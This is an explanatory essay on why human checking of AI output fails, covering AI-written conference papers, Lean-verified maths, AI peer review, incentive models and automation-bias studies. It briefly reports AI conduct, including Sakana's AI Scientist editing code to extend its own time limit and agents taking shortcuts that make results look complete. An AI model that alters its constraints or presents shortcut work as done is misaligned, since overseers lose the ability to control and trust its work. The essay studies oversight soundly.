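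AI systems look more capable on tests with known answers. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Anthropic says AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later. On another test, of scientific work by agents, R&D World reports Anthropic's own figure of 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, compared with 24.7% for its predecessor. Newer models might therefore do better than Opus 4.8 did on the two NeurIPS questions, though skill at tasks with known answers may not include knowing when to persist with an idea.

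### Analysis and write-up

The authors rejected both papers, giving one a score of two out of six and the other a score of one. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. He called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The agents tended to drop attractive claims and report negative results instead, and one caught a statistical error that had briefly seemed to reverse its main finding. But the experiments were largely inconclusive, and the papers were hard to read. Both exceeded the conference's page limit. The personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the human authors' version had 15.

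The agents could call on AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This copy never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although the criticism called for different data or a new approach. The AI reviews identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but they also listed many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight.

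Kirgis and colleagues point out that their test can't show that AI is already better at judging research than at doing it, because both papers were bad. An AI reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. In the terms used earlier for loan officers, it would have a perfect catch rate and an unknown number of false overrides.

Two papers is a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. But a second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, reproduced nearly all the same failures. For now, a scientist who hands over a whole project can expect working code and a draft paper, but will still need to decide for herself whether the experiments answer the question.

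### A result is not a method

To make that decision, she needs to know how the agent got its result. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, draws on fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. The team there gives agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary laboratory tasks, like running an analysis or making a plot, then reviews the outputs and logs. In the cases Passi and Singh describe, an agent seemed to have completed its task, but closer review showed that the result came from a shortcut, misaligned data, a flawed reference, or a choice in the prompt that changed what the team was testing.

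Suppose an agent has to compare gene activity with disease severity, and two tables list the same patients in different orders. If the agent joins the tables row by row, it matches one patient's gene activity with another's disease severity. It can still produce a tidy plot and a plausible statistic. The plot wouldn't reveal the mistake, so a reviewer would have to check the line of code that joined the tables.

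Passi and Singh distinguish a result from a method, an agreed and often validated way of doing a task that lets others trust, reproduce or contest the result. An agent makes up its procedure as it goes along and revises it when it runs into an obstacle. Their older example is The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments faster. The result might still have been correct, but it wouldn't have come from the experiment the researchers had set up.

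Human scientists also improvise. They may write in a paper that they "cleaned the data" and leave out a dozen judgements about which measurements were errors, but they made those judgements and can defend them when a colleague asks. If an agent made them and nobody read the log, there may be no one who can defend them. Reproducibility doesn't solve this. Both of Kirgis's agents supplied a script that would regenerate every result in the paper, but such a script would also regenerate the misaligned plot.

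### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Mathematics should be the easiest field to check, because a reader can tell whether a proof is right without running an experiment. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, in 372 groups. The results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science.

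Many of the results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem as a precise formal statement, then writes a proof in which every step must follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. A bug in the kernel or an unjustified extra axiom could undermine this, but Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so an extra axiom is easy to look for.

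Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, and familiar notation can mislead them. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so Lean will accept a proof that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n*, which is false as most readers would understand it. A theorem can also have conditions that nothing satisfies. For example, it is easy to prove that every even prime number above two is a perfect square, because no such primes exist.

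A Lean proof saves people a lot of reading because the kernel checks the argument, and they need to examine only the statement and its definitions. They still have to judge whether the theorem is interesting and work out why it is true. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that mathematicians also value the techniques and connections they find while working on a problem, and that some doubt whether the AI-generated solutions are clear enough to build on.

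Much of OpenAI's release lacked even the guarantee of formal verification. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, reports 300 main results formalised in Lean for 719 manuscripts, a ratio of about 42%. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean would have rejected a proof if a wrong sign broke one of its steps. But if the wrong sign were in the formal statement itself, Lean might accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

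Mathematicians at first reacted mostly to the volume and readability of the papers, and the biggest claims remained unconfirmed. The independent advisory group that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He understood so little of the paper that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". This is one reader's reaction to one paper, but an unreadable proof without a Lean version is close to useless because neither a person nor a machine can check it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and objected to releasing papers before humans have begun to verify them.

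The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, while experts normally take months or years to accept a major theorem. Checking work also takes longer than producing it in other fields, which usually have no tool like Lean to help.

### Reviewers who accept the task and skip the reading

In most of science the formal check is peer review, in which researchers, usually unpaid, read each other's papers and advise an editor. It was unreliable long before AI. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

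AI lets a reviewer produce a plausible report without reading the paper. Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, models what follows, in a special case of the wider question of when checking is worth a reviewer's effort. Each potential reviewer can decline the invitation, accept and read, or accept and submit an AI-written report. Declining is worth zero. Accepting has a baseline payoff *R*, which is negative because of the deadlines and forms. A respectable report earns a reward *ψ*, and reading costs *c*, which is lower for more conscientious people. If *γ* measures how plausible an AI-written report looks, on a scale from 0 to 1, then without any detection the payoffs are

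reading: *R* + *ψ* − *c*

not reading: *R* + *ψγ*

In an example with *R* = −2 and *ψ* = 5, reading costs are spread evenly between 0 and 6. While AI reports look poor, only the half of people whose reading cost is below 3 accept, and they all read the paper. Once *γ* reaches 0.4 (in general, −*R*/*ψ*), accepting without reading is no worse than declining, so the other half also accept and submit AI reports. An editor now finds twice as many willing reviewers, but if she invites three, an average of only 1.5 read the paper. At *γ* = 0.7, reading is worthwhile only for the quarter of people whose cost is below 1.5, so on average fewer than one of her three reviewers reads it.

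Hakobyan concludes that editors should then use detection software and accept a larger share of papers. In the model, authors compete by polishing their manuscripts, and polishing helps them more when reviewers read the papers. Detection removes AI reports, so the remaining reports count for more and authors polish more. The editor compensates authors for this extra work by accepting more papers. This compensation is needed only because the model rules out any reform that leaves authors worse off. The model also treats AI reports as pure noise and assumes that reviewers ignore the risk of detection when they decide whether to read, so detection cannot deter them from using AI.

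That last assumption is too harsh, because AI review scores carry some information, though less than human scores. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied all 75,800 reviews for the AI conference ICLR 2026, of which a detection tool classed 21% as AI-generated. If you pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the average AI score ranks the accepted one higher about 71% of the time, compared with 82% for the average human score and 50% for chance. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the conference used the human scores in making its decisions.

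Baumann and colleagues also oppose AI-written reviews because AI reviewers agree with each other too much and because authors can game the scores. In a simulation with 60 papers, AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did, so a second AI review added less than a second human one. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. The difference in similarity was much smaller in the real conference reviews. When a language model rewrote papers without changing the science, AI reviewers raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points. An author can do this with one prompt and without breaking any current conference rule.

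They argue against letting AI write the reviews, but AI can be used in other ways. They report that AAAI, another AI conference, supplied AI reviews alongside human ones in 2026, and that participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. Participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues. At ICLR in 2025, an AI tool commented on reviewers' drafts, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. In both cases, a person still had to judge the paper.

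Bans are hard to enforce. In 2026 ICML, a third AI conference, used watermarked files to catch reviewers who had explicitly agreed not to use language models. It flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result. Watermarks only detect reviewers who give the file to a model, so someone who wrote a vague review herself without reading the paper would pass.

### Who gets the credit

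Credit in science goes to whoever had the idea, and AI makes it harder to tell who that was. Suppose a biologist tells a model about her unpublished findings, and the model proposes an explanation that builds on them. The model contributed to the discovery, but the discovery also depended on her findings.

OpenAI faced a complaint of this kind in September 2026, when it claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Information Age reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem themselves, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. A Lean proof can't settle the dispute, because it shows only that a theorem is true. Finding out where the idea came from would require records of what people had told the model, and the company that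 owns the model usually holds them.

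## Why would a sensible reviewer stop checking?

A peer reviewer who submits an AI-written report without reading the paper saves hours of work and usually loses nothing if the paper turns out to be wrong. Psychologists describe people who stop checking a machine as complacent or biased. Economists start from incentives, since checking takes effort and the person who does it may get little of the benefit. If incentives are the main reason people stop checking, a reviewer can know exactly how often a machine fails and still decide not to check.

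### Formal authority without information

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which models a boss and a subordinate. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts that model to a person working with an AI.

In the original model, the boss has to choose one of several projects that look alike from the outside, or do nothing. One project is best for the boss, another is best for the subordinate, and at least one would be a disaster for both. A boss who hasn't studied the projects won't pick one at random, because it might be a disaster. If the subordinate has studied them and recommends one, the boss should accept it. It is probably the subordinate's favourite, but it is still better for the boss than doing nothing. The subordinate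 then has real authority over the choice, even though the boss keeps formal authority.

Like the boss, a loan officer who hasn't opened the file has the right to decide but no reason to prefer her own guess to the score, so it makes sense for her to follow the score. It is harder to explain why she didn't open the file.

### How a better AI reduces effort

In the version by Athey and colleagues, a firm gives the final decision either to a person or to an AI. With probability *E*, the AI learns what every project is worth, at no extra cost, and picks the firm's favourite. Otherwise it learns nothing. The person learns what every project is worth with probability *e*, which also measures her effort, and this effort lowers her payoff by *g*(*e*). (Here *e* always means effort, not the machine's error rate as in the first section.) Her favourite project is worth *b* to her and the firm's favourite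 is worth *βb* to her, where *β* is above 0 and at most 1. The closer *β* is to 1, the more her interests match the firm's.

Suppose the person has the final decision. If she learns what the projects are worth, she gets *b*. If she doesn't, she follows the AI's recommendation when it has one, which is worth *βb* to her. Her expected payoff is

*eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − *g*(*e*).

More effort gives her a better chance of getting *b*, but she gives up the AI's recommendation, which is worth *Eβb* on average. She stops where the net gain from a little more effort equals its cost, *g*′(*e*):

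(1 − *Eβ*)*b* = *g*′(*e*).

If the AI has the final decision, what she learns matters only when the AI has learned nothing. Her payoff is then *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*), and she stops where

(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*).

Both left-hand sides shrink as *E* rises, so the person puts in less effort when the AI is better, whoever decides. As an example, let *g*(*e*) = *e*²/2, so that *g*′(*e*) = *e*, with *b* = 1 and *β* = 0.8. The table also gives the firm's expected payoff if its favourite project is worth 1 to it and the person's favourite is worth 0.8 to it.

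| | No AI | *E* = 0.5 | *E* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort when the person decides | 1 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Effort when the AI decides | – | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Firm's payoff when the person decides | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Firm's payoff when the AI decides | – | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Giving her the final decision does keep her more alert, because she can use what she learns to get the project she prefers. This works only if she disagrees with the firm somewhat. If she fully shares the firm's goals (*β* = 1), the two conditions are identical and the right to decide adds nothing to her effort, because she has no reason to protect the decision from an AI that shares those goals too.

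Athey and colleagues describe the loss of effort as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". A later experiment with recruiters tested this idea.

### Why a firm might prefer a weaker AI

In the example, the firm does worse with a free AI that succeeds half the time than with no AI. Without an AI, the person always finds out what the projects are worth. With the AI, she still makes the final decision, but there is a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4) that neither of them finds out, and the firm then gets nothing. An AI that succeeded only one time in ten would give the firm a payoff of about 0.75, which is more than it gets with the AI that succeeds half the time.

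The firm's preference for a weaker AI disappears once a very good one is available. At *E* = 0.95, the person does almost nothing when the AI decides, but the firm is better off than with any weaker AI. Athey and colleagues also show that the firm always wants a better AI if the person's goals are far enough from its own, or if her effort hardly responds to the AI's quality. The problem occurs at intermediate quality, where the AI discourages people from making an effort but can't yet replace them.

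They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which a firm deliberately biases towards outcomes its staff dislike, so that staff work harder to avoid its recommendations. The firm can benefit if the bias hurts the staff sufficiently more than it hurts the firm. This is a theoretical possibility, and they give no example of a firm that has tried it.

The AI in the basic model either gives the right answer or gives none, while the scoring system at the loan desk scores every applicant and is sometimes wrong. The model therefore explains why a reviewer stops looking for her own answer, but we need a different model to explain whether she checks the machine's answer for mistakes.

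### What it costs to pay for accuracy

Bastani and Cachon's *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) finds that when an AI's output is nearly always right, the amount an employer must pay to keep someone checking it rises as the AI improves. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and the reviewer catches an error with probability *e*, at a cost to her of *e*²/2. The employer can't see her effort, so it pays her a reward *R* for each output that turns out to be correct. An output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and she misses it, so her expected payoff is

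*R*[1 − *p*(1 − *e*)] − *e*²/2.

A little more effort adds *Rp* to her expected pay and costs her *e*. She therefore chooses *e* = *Rp*, and to keep her at a given level of effort the employer has to pay *R* = *e*/*p*. For a catch rate of 50%:

| AI error rate | Reward per correct output | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 5 | 9,950 |
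| 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 | 999,500 |

Her effort costs 0.125 units in every row. If that represents $1.25 of a loan officer's time, the bank must pay her $50 for each correct file at the highest error rate and $5,000 at the lowest. Nearly all of this money rewards her for files that the machine got right. The reward grows in proportion to 1/*p*, and the pay per error caught grows roughly in proportion to 1/*p*², because the bank pays more per file and she catches fewer errors.

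Yin and colleagues show that the 1/*p* growth extends beyond these formulas to any case where pay is linear in the number of correct outputs, extra effort gets steadily harder and brings diminishing returns, and the reviewer cares only about her average pay. Paying for the correct outputs in a random sample doesn't avoid this growth either.

They also prove that nonlinear pay, such as a bonus for exceeding some level of accuracy, can't stop the cost from growing without limit as errors become rarer. The minimum cost they prove here is much lower, because it grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples.

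### Ways around the paradox

The proof for nonlinear pay assumes a single pay rule that has to work at every error rate. An employer who knows *p* can pay far less. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% and the bank pays the officer $8,240 for each batch of 1,000 files with no mistakes, and nothing otherwise. She earns the bonus about 61% of the time if she catches half the errors, compared with 37% if she catches none. Catching half is her best choice, and the bank spends about $5 per file on average, instead of $5,000.

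To award the bonus, the bank has to find out whether all 1,000 files were right, which is the work it hired her to do. She also loses the bonus 39% of the time even when she makes the effort the bank wanted. But the example shows that the enormous sums in the table come from a particular way of paying people, not from the AI's accuracy alone.

Yin and colleagues also assume that pay can't be negative, which rules out fines. Fining an officer for each missed error has the same effect on her effort as an equal reward for each correct output, but she rarely has to pay the fine. At an error rate of 0.1%, the fine would need to be $5,000. An officer who catches half of the errors would pay it once in every 2,000 files, or $2.50 per file on average, which the bank could add to her salary. That average is the same at every error rate, but the fine has to rise as errors become rarer. At one error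 in 100,000, it would have to be $500,000, which few employees could pay. As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for finding seeded errors, because the employer controls how often those occur.

In the table, the AI is also equally likely to be wrong on every file. Suppose instead that it is still wrong 1% of the time overall, but all its errors are in a tenth of the files, such as those of self-employed applicants, and the officer can tell which files these are. Within that tenth the error rate is 10%, so the reward per correct file falls from 50 to 5, and the bank doesn't have to pay for checking the rest. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarizing Bastani and Cachon's work, likewise says that an AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses is cheaper to supervise than one that is equally reliable everywhere.

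Where errors are rare and unpredictable, the summary lists three options for a rational firm. It can limit or delay its use of the AI, rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. A firm may also keep a reviewer on an ordinary salary and call this human oversight. In these models, a reviewer paid this way does no checking, so the firm suffers the same failures as if it relied on the AI entirely, while also paying the reviewer.

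### Neglect that makes sense for everyone

Sometimes it is right not to check. *Rational neglect* means skipping a check that isn't worth the resources it takes, even counting everyone's losses. In *harmful neglect*, the check would be worthwhile overall, but the reviewer skips it because they bear too little of the loss. The two look the same on the screen because in both cases the reviewer approves the output without reading it.

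*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the error rate below which it is rational not to check. In its example, a worker checks an AI's draft. A defect takes an average of five minutes to find and ten minutes to repair. If she misses it, someone will need 600 minutes to deal with the consequences, so repairing it saves 590 minutes. A minute of checking finds an existing defect about one time in five. On average, the first minute therefore saves more time than it takes only if the error rate is above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%.

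Above that rate she should keep checking until the chance that she has missed a defect falls to 0.85%. This takes about 12 minutes if the AI makes errors in 10% of its drafts, and about four if it makes them in 2%. Either way, 0.85% of drafts still go out with a defect. So a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold, and then she should stop checking altogether. The constant 0.85% depends on a specific assumption about how people search, and it drifts when Lijo changes that assumption. The conclusion that sensible people check less as errors become rarer is more robust.

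Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people put in less effort when an AI makes a confident prediction. The best policy in their study was to let the AI decide those cases alone and give the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. The employer therefore didn't need to fix the loss of effort on the confident cases. An employer can copy this policy safely only if the AI's confidence is justified.

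### Neglect that costs someone else

Lijo's worker treats the 600 minutes as her own, even if a colleague in another department will have to spend them. If she counts only a tenth of that time, a missed defect loses her 60 minutes, finding it saves her 50, and her threshold for checking rises from 0.85% to 10%. When the AI's error rate is between those two figures, she will skip checks that would have saved the organisation time. Below 0.85%, skipping them saves the organisation time too. A peer reviewer who bears none of the consequences of a bad paper has no threshold, because on these terms checking never saves the reviewer time.

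*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. A worker can do a task by hand, or give it to an AI and either accept the result or check it. In the paper's main example, success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, and failure is worth −6 and −12. The worker's effort also lowers her payoff, and lowers the institution's by 30% as much. She succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Suppose that the effort of doing the task by hand lowers her payoff by 2, and that she is no good at spotting the AI's errors.

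| | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She does the task by hand | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| She accepts the AI's output unchecked | 3.1 | 4.9 |

She uses the AI, and the institution loses 2.0. She knows that the AI fails more often than she does, but saving effort matters more to her than avoiding the extra failures.

The institution would have been better off with a worse AI. If the AI succeeded 60% of the time, she would get 2.4 from using it and 2.5 from working by hand, so she would do the work herself. Somewhere between 60% and 65%, she switches from doing all the work by hand to leaving it all to the AI, and the institution doesn't recover its loss until the AI succeeds about 73% of the time. Huang and colleagues argue that this may be why oversight can fail suddenly rather than gradually. The switch is abrupt because each task she hands over brings her the same gain, so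 she hands over all of them or none. When they add a drawback that grows as she delegates more, she shifts gradually, but her interests still conflict with the institution's.

Workers who are good at checking, by contrast, can use the AI and correct its errors, which benefits the institution. The model therefore predicts that the same tool will improve some people's work and damage others', depending more on how well they check than on how efficiently they work by hand.

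Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data from one clinician in a set of chest X-ray readings. A reading counted as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded on 17 of 38 cases alone and on 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone succeeded on 14. With the AI, the clinician spent about a third less time on each case. The model predicts this pattern for a weak checker, but a difference of one or two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues do not present the example as a test.

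An institution's interests can also differ from those of the people it serves. A bank that wrongly declines the shopkeeper loses some interest payments, but he may lose his shop. The amount of checking that makes sense for the bank can therefore still be harmful neglect to him, and no bonus scheme based on the bank's profits will correct that.

### Pride, dismissal and liability

Taken literally, these models predict that an employee on a fixed salary will never check anything. Many do, so the models are incomplete, but pay does seem to matter. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) traces much of people's over-reliance on AI to their incentives. It found that people tend to accept the AI's recommendation when they aren't adequately rewarded for questioning it. Bonuses that adapted to the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI. But they also made the work more mentally demanding,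 so people completed fewer tasks, and the bonuses could lead people to rely less on the AI even when it was clearly better. The models above leave out this last effect because they assume that a reviewer never spoils a correct output.

Professional pride is the most obvious thing the models leave out. Pride in catching errors works like a reward for each catch, so it fades as catches become rare. But if an officer takes pride in reading every file properly, whatever she finds, the AI's accuracy doesn't affect her effort. A profession that teaches this second kind of pride could escape the paradox. The Wharton summary says that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when an AI rarely fails, but it gives no measurements to support this.

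The threat of dismissal works like a large fine. Suppose losing her job would cost the loan officer $50,000, and the bank dismisses anyone who misses an error. With the same assumption about effort as before and an error rate of 0.1%, the threat is more than enough to make her check every file as thoroughly as she can, if the bank is certain to discover each miss. If the bank discovers only one miss in 100, her best choice is to catch only 5% of the errors. Many errors at a loan desk are hard to discover. The bank will notice when a bad loan defaults, but a good applicant whom it wrongly declined goes away without the bank learning of its mistake.

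Legal liability has the same weakness and can also push a reviewer towards approval. If her employer or a court would blame her more for overriding a good recommendation than for following a bad one, she is safest agreeing with the machine. The penalty has to depend on whether she examined the case, or at least be as heavy for a wrong approval as for a wrong refusal, if it is to encourage checking.

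Huang and colleagues consider a more direct incentive, in which an employer who can observe checking pays for it instead of for its results. In their model, this leads more workers to check and reduces the range of cases where the AI makes the work worse. But the employer has to be able to recognize real checking, and the loan officer who has a file open for six minutes may be doing something else.

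### When nobody knows the error rate

So far we have assumed that the reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong. In practice she has to guess, and guessing too low can waste more time than guessing too high. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes that an error-prone AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per draft on checking and repairs, but dealing with the extra defects she lets through brings the total loss to about 33 minutes. A worker who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about seven minutes, by checking too much. An employer who measures only the time workers spend on each draft will prefer the first worker.

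Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers, using a Claude model to check short briefs about company accounts. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. When 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure and the reviewer knew it, no errors got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked at a line that exposed it, so the failures came from not looking rather than from poor judgement. This was a small experiment by one researcher on one model that was told how much time each lookup and missed error would take, and Lijo says that it shows nothing directly about people. It does show that replacing the human reviewer with an AI doesn't remove the problem, since an AI that weighs the time spent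 checking against the time lost to errors can also decide not to check.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge an AI's capability as the AI improves. In the model, workers' beliefs about the AI determine how much effort they make, and so whether a better AI improves joint results. Huang and colleagues find that overestimating the AI leads to more unchecked work and lower quality, while underestimating it leads people to do more by hand, which reduces both the gains and the losses.

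Experience corrects these beliefs poorly when errors are rare. The testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt study caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Boredom may explain this, but learning could have had the same effect. Someone who starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are and sees 50 harmless ones would reasonably put the chance that the next is dangerous at about one in 52. But seeing 50 harmless commands is also quite compatible with 5% of all commands being dangerous.

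A reviewer who has stopped reading has even weaker evidence, because she sees no errors whether or not there are any, yet she may take this as proof that the AI is reliable. In Lijo's example, the worker would need to check about 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects before she could be 95% confident that the error rate was below the threshold for skipping the check. A loan officer's unread approvals would not count toward such a total, even if she had made 10,000 of them and heard no complaints.

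## Do professionals catch the errors in machine advice?

A reviewer who never opens the files can't find out how often the machine is wrong. Researchers can measure what people miss by deliberately planting errors in the advice, and they have found that the share people catch varies widely with the task and with their experience. Professionals also reject a good deal of correct advice.

### Divided attention, obedience and rare targets

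Even a reviewer with strong incentives to check can miss errors if she has other tasks. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they also had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse than the others at detecting its failures.

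When monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, regardless of changes in the system's reliability. So they were able to see the failures, but had stopped looking for them when they had other work to do.

Students in Skitka's flight simulation, described in the first section, often missed events that their automated aid failed to announce (errors of omission) and followed most of its false instructions (errors of commission). They steered no more accurately than students without the aid and found the work just as hard, so the aid didn't seem to free their attention for anything else.

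Professional pilots also followed false instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

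Professionals may also misremember what they checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A bank that asks its officers to explain their approvals could get sincere descriptions of checks they never made.

Skitka suggests that people choose the easiest option, put in less effort when they share a task (even with a computer), and defer to a machine they think is smarter than they are. Aviation Today adds that a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the computer.

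People also miss things because those things are rare, whether or not a machine is involved. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures for a target missed a much larger share of targets when few pictures contained one. If the same is true of checking an AI's work, even a reviewer who is trying hard will catch a smaller share of the errors as the AI improves, because errors will be rarer.

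### Experience and the difficulty of the check

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

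*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar test with nine readers and 20 brain scans. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature of an artery as an aneurysm (a bulge that can burst). The readers assessed each scan with and without the AI's marks.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable: false AI finding |
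|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

The second column is a strict catch rate, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong category but then chose another wrong one still counts as missing the error. The fall from about 80% probably overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, since correct suggestions may have helped radiologists reach 80%. The brain-scan study avoids this problem by comparing the same scans with and without AI, but each of its percentages comes from only 30 readings.

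Experience helped in both studies. It seems to have protected the most experienced readers of brain scans completely, but the most experienced readers of mammograms still missed more than half of the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check independently.

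Clinicians did better with electrocardiograms, traces of the heart's electrical activity, perhaps because these are easier to check. The trace itself shows the rhythm, so a trained clinician can compare it with the computer's diagnosis. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% of cases the patient received unnecessary drugs.

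Doctors can also recognise what an image shows and still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents assessed breast images alongside AI estimates of cancer risk, some of which were wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the treatment plan to follow the estimate. If the researchers had scored only the category, they would have counted these cases as errors caught.

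### When the right answer is within reach

In many jobs people can ignore the machine and use other sources. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a trial, described in *Trust or Verify?*, to test whether doctors would do so. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult the usual medical references and, if they wished, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

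Those doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for doctors who received the unaltered recommendations. The trial doesn't report how often doctors caught the wrong advice, but we can estimate it. If these averages cover all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, doctors were right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. The other group had good advice rather than none, so only part of the gap comes from doctors being misled, and the rest comes from losing good advice.

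*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which the right answer was even easier to find. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, beside a list marking each of the pupil's five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which the fair grade was 8, and the rest saw one with a single correct answer, for which it was 2. The researchers told teachers at random that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked what grade the work deserved.

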